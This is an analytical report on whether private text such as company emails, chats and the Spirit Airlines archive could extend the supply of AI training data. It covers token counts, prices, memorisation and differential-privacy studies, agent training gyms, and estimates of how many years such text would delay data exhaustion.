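| Lines of code | 10 | 30 million | 0.3 billion | 30 million | 0.3 billion |
| Total | | | 48 billion | | 215 billion |

The emails and Teams messages in the press reports come to about 10 billion tokens, or 0.07% of a 15-trillion-token training set. The November total is about 1.4% of such a set. These counts predate the exclusions that the union won and any removal of duplicates, so Google can probably use less text than this. Longer emails would raise the total. At 470 tokens each, the length measured in the Enron sample, the November emails alone would hold almost 900 billion tokens, many of them repeated.

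Spirit's file count casts doubt on Educating Silicon's decision to ignore company documents because people write far more emails. Spirit had about 21 emails for every file in the November count, but a file is usually longer than an email. On the table's assumptions, the files hold about three-quarters as much text as the emails, and on the August counts they hold six times as much. For the files to hold only a tenth as much text as the emails in the November count, the average file would have to be only about 130 tokens long, or the emails would have to be as long as Enron's. Either is possible, and many files are images or near-empty spreadsheets. These are also one airline's records, and they don't cover the personal email that the blog's worldwide count includes.

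Google's $10 million is about $1,000 per million tokens based on the emails and Teams messages in the press reports, $210 based on the full August count, and $47 based on the November count. The true price of the text is lower because Google also bought billions of fare records and other operational data, but the cost of deidentification is extra.

Matching the public web's 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text would take about 470 archives the size of Spirit's, costing $4.7 billion, based on the November count, or about 10,000 archives costing $100 billion, based on the press figures. Filtering would raise the number of archives needed, since Spirit's totals are for raw text. The current trade is far smaller. The $100 million of deals that Protege handled would buy between 0.1 and 2 trillion tokens at Spirit's prices, even if all the money had gone on text.

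A shortage of sellers may limit labs more than money does. If the brokers' figure of $45 billion were correct and labs spent all of it on archives like Spirit's, they could buy between 45 and 960 trillion tokens. But large companies rarely go bankrupt and sell everything, and most of SimpleClosure's clients are startups with only a few years of records. A company that is still in business risks exposing its trade secrets and losing the trust of its staff and customers if it sells its mail.

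## What non-public text is worth in training, and how many years it buys

A token count gives a text message the same weight, word for word, as an encyclopedia article, but developers care about how much each token improves a model. Villalobos and colleagues' working definition of quality is that one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model. Nobody outside the labs knows the quality of private messages by that definition. No published experiment appears to have trained one model on emails or chats and another on the same amount of web text, then compared their general abilities. The nearest evidence comes from tweets and the Enron emails.

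### Tweets and Enron emails as training text

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether training on trivial social media posts makes models worse. They built two sets of 1.22 million tokens each from a million tweets. The "junk" set contained posts under 30 tokens long with more than 500 likes, replies and reposts, and the control set contained posts over 100 tokens long with no likes, replies or reposts. They further trained four finished models on one set or a mixture of the two, then briefly trained them to follow instructions.

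Private messages are as short as the junk tweets but don't go viral, so the useful comparison separates the effect of length from that of popularity. Xing and colleagues made this comparison with Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that it answered with step-by-step reasoning, and on RULER, which measures whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

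| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Long tweets | 75.2 | 90.1 |
| Short tweets | 65.2 | 73.2 |
| Long tweets that nobody shared (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Short, popular tweets (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Retraining on short tweets lowered scores on the science questions about as much as retraining on ordinary web pages, so much of that loss probably comes from retraining a finished model at all. Scores fell further, to 57.2, only when the tweets were also popular. On RULER, the model retrained on short tweets scored 17 points below the models retrained on web pages and on long tweets. If these results carry over to chat messages, such messages would be poor material for teaching a model to handle long documents but not unusually bad for reasoning.

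This finding may not carry over to chat messages. Unlike most tweets, they belong to conversations, and a developer could train on whole conversations (about 150 messages of 7 tokens each make a text of 1,000 tokens). Xing and colleagues also trained finished models on a small amount of tweets, whereas a developer would mix messages into trillions of tokens of other text from the start. When junk made up only 20% of the mixture, Llama's scores were within a point of the control's. This gives little reason to fear a modest share of chat messages, but it doesn't show that they would help.

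Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, trained small language models on mixtures of public-domain text and then on real emails from Enron. They measured perplexity (how uncertain a model is about the next token) on emails held back for the test. Choosing the public mixture to suit the emails cut perplexity by up to 16% compared with standard mixtures. They did not test whether training on email makes a model better at anything besides email, which a developer running out of web text needs to know.

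### Models can repeat what they read

A model trained on private text may repeat it to strangers. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia passages, using each address exactly once, and trained GPT-2 XL and two newer models on those passages. When they prompted the models with 25,000 random ten-token snippets of web text, the models produced some of the addresses.

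Up to a third of the addresses that leaked did so only later in training, after the model had processed text containing similar names. When Borkar and colleagues removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped appearing. They also found that adding some people's addresses could make a model leak other people's up to 7.5 times as often. Removing some addresses could also expose others, so an opt-out protects the people who use it but can increase the risk for those who stay in.

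These were addresses, which follow a predictable pattern, not the contents of messages. Each address also made up a much larger share of this small training set than any single email would of a set with trillions of tokens. The experiments show that one exposure can be enough, but they don't measure how often a large model would repeat a private letter.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits this risk with a mathematical guarantee. The usual method changes ordinary training as follows:

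1. The program picks a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, it computes the gradient, meaning the change to the model's parameters that would make that example easier to predict.
3. It shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, so that no single example can move the model far.
4. It averages the gradients, adds random noise and updates the model.
5. It repeats these steps while keeping a running total of how much the updates could reveal.

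The guarantee compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's data. If *A* is the training procedure and *O* is any set of models it could produce, then

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 2, including a person's data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ.

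Google has trained a whole model this way, with a billion parameters and ε of at most 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). When its developers prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorised text, while every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some. But VaultGemma scored 52% on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, against 71% for Gemma 3 1B, a same-sized model trained without the privacy guarantee. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11% against 40%. Its developers judged it comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier.

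Training VaultGemma also took 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion. Each of its 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model of this size needs only 20 billion tokens, although developers usually train small models on far more.

Even so, the guarantee covers a single sequence, not everything a person writes. Someone who writes 200 words a day, the average implied by Educating Silicon's counts, fills about 450 such sequences in five years. The simplest way to extend the guarantee to a whole person is to multiply ε by the number of sequences, which gives about 900, too large to be useful. The real protection may be better than this bound, but a firm guarantee for each person would require more noise. Chen and colleagues protected each Enron user's emails as a unit, and describe this guarantee as stronger and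 more demanding.

More computing power does not necessarily make up for the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise and fitted a function that predicts performance between those points. The best model for a given amount of computing was typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. Past a certain point, extra computing barely helped unless the developer also accepted weaker privacy or collected data from more people, which favours a platform with a billion users over the buyer of one company's archive.

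A developer could limit the drawbacks of differential privacy by training normally on public text and adding noise only for the private part. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, mostly products that appeared after GPT-J's original training. The model then wrote articles on those topics, and an automated checker measured the share of correct claims. Ordinary training raised that share from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, it reached 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, the latter no better than before the extra training.

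The private training did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge, but a new fact had to recur several times before the model learned it, as expected with a method that hides rare details. This result weakens the argument that private text would supply knowledge missing from the web, since much of that knowledge appears in only a few people's messages. The noise should interfere less with learning habits that many people share, such as how they answer a complaint.

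### Records of work as practice for agents

The strongest case for private text is that workplace records can show how people did a job from start to finish, while public web pages more often show only the result. This argument doesn't depend on how many such records exist. 科创板日报 gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. A support ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and the code archive shows the change that fixed it.

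AI companies use such records to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software. Surge AI, a data company, buys archives to build what it calls "reinforcement-learning gyms", in which agents practise tasks. In a gym that simulates an office, an agent might receive the login ticket along with a mailbox, a chat system and a copy of the code. It tries to fix the fault, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the successful steps more likely next time. The archive supplies realistic problems and clutter, and the agent can attempt each problem many times.

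Nick Heiner, who leads this work at Surge, considers the variety and depth of conversations more important than volume. He thinks the Slack messages alone from a firm with rich discussions can be more valuable than another firm's chats, emails and calendars combined. Heiner is well placed to know, but Surge also sells the results. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review noted that no company had released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. Some developers do run such tests privately. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade, describes model makers that measure what purchased data adds to a model and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess.

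The same report prices one complete step-by-step record of a work task at about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400). That much money would buy 1.4 million tokens of ordinary company text, even at the highest price estimated for the Spirit Airlines archive. Buyers are paying for a well-documented task, largely regardless of how many words the record contains. A few good archives could therefore make agents much better at office work while adding almost nothing to the supply of text for general training.

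### From tokens to years

For general training, quantity does matter, and a simple formula converts it into time:

delay in years = log₁₀(new stock ÷ old stock) ÷ yearly growth of training sets in orders of magnitude

The logarithm is needed because training sets grow by a multiple each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that they grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 2.4), with a 95% range of 0.27 to 0.48. The table gives delays at those rates and at a slower one.

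| New stock ÷ old stock | Growth of 0.48 (3 times a year) | Growth of 0.38 (2.4 times) | Growth of 0.27 (1.9 times) | Growth of 0.15 (1.4 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 6 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 5.2 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 2.6 years | 3.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 5.3 years | 7.4 years | 13.3 years |

Adding private text to public text makes the total stock six times as large if there is five times as much private text, and eleven times as large if there is ten times as much. At Epoch's growth rate, this would delay running out of text by 2.0 years in the first case and 2.7 in the second. The dispute over whether the ratio is five or ten therefore changes the estimate by about eight months.

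Epoch's paper makes three statements about the delay that don't quite agree. Its main text says that closed platforms and instant messages would together delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. That calculation starts from an upper estimate of the indexed web, about 1,000 trillion tokens, and triples it to 3,000 trillion. The formula gives 1.3 years for a tripling, perhaps because Epoch's full model, unlike the formula, has growth slowing after about 2030. Adding the same 2,000 trillion tokens to Epoch's central estimate of 510 trillion gives 1.8 years.

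The appendix says that instant messages alone would add 50% to the stock and delay its exhaustion by less than a year, which fits the formula's result of about six months. It also says that closed platforms alone would add "a couple years", which can't be right if platforms and messages together add only a year and a half. Adding Epoch's 760 trillion tokens of platform text to the indexed web gives a delay of about one year.

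### What a developer could realistically gain

All these figures assume that one developer gets every token and that private text is as useful as web text. A more cautious estimate starts with 510 trillion public tokens and 2,400 trillion non-public ones. If 25% of each survives filtering and the developer can obtain only a tenth of the non-public part, 127.5 trillion public tokens and 60 trillion non-public ones remain. The non-public tokens make the stock 1.47 times as large, which adds 0.44 years, or about five months.

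The delay depends heavily on the assumption that a developer could obtain a tenth of the non-public text. If the developer could obtain half, the delay would be 1.4 years. The assumption that 25% of text survives filtering makes no difference as long as it applies equally to public and non-public text. If only 10% of the non-public text survived, and the public share stayed at 25%, the delay would fall to a little over two months. Using the corrected total of 5,500 trillion non-public tokens would raise the delay to ten months, if a tenth were obtainable and both kinds of text were filtered equally.

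The same formula works for particular sources, again assuming they are as usable as web text:

- Everything on Facebook and Instagram, including posts that only friends can see, would buy Meta about two and a half months on Epoch's figures.
- A year of ChatGPT prompts, at 57 trillion tokens, would buy OpenAI about six weeks.
- The Spirit Airlines archive would buy Google about four hours on the November count of its contents, and about 11 minutes on the emails and Teams messages in the press reports.

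When text runs short, developers can still improve models by training larger ones on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that doing this with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could sustain progress for another three to six years, though at a slowing rate and with 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Even the full stock of non-public text would add less time than that at the current growth rate.

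### Training sets since 2024

The largest training set that Epoch's forecast listed was for Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, at 15 trillion tokens. A year later, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These sets are 2.4 and 2.7 times as large as Llama 3's, in line with Epoch's growth rates.

But part of this growth came from outside the public web. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen3's training text. Llama 4's data included images, public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant. Also, not every leading open model used a larger training set. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, barely more than Meta used for Llama 3.

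The largest training sets held 36 to 40 trillion tokens in April 2025. If they kept growing 2.4 times a year, they would reach the effective stock of 300 trillion in the second half of 2027. If each tenfold increase took twice as long, they would reach it around the start of 2030, and non-public text would delay exhaustion by twice as much in every case, or about eleven months instead of five in the cautious one. The slowdown alone would postpone exhaustion by more than two years, about as much as all the non-public text would at the current rate.
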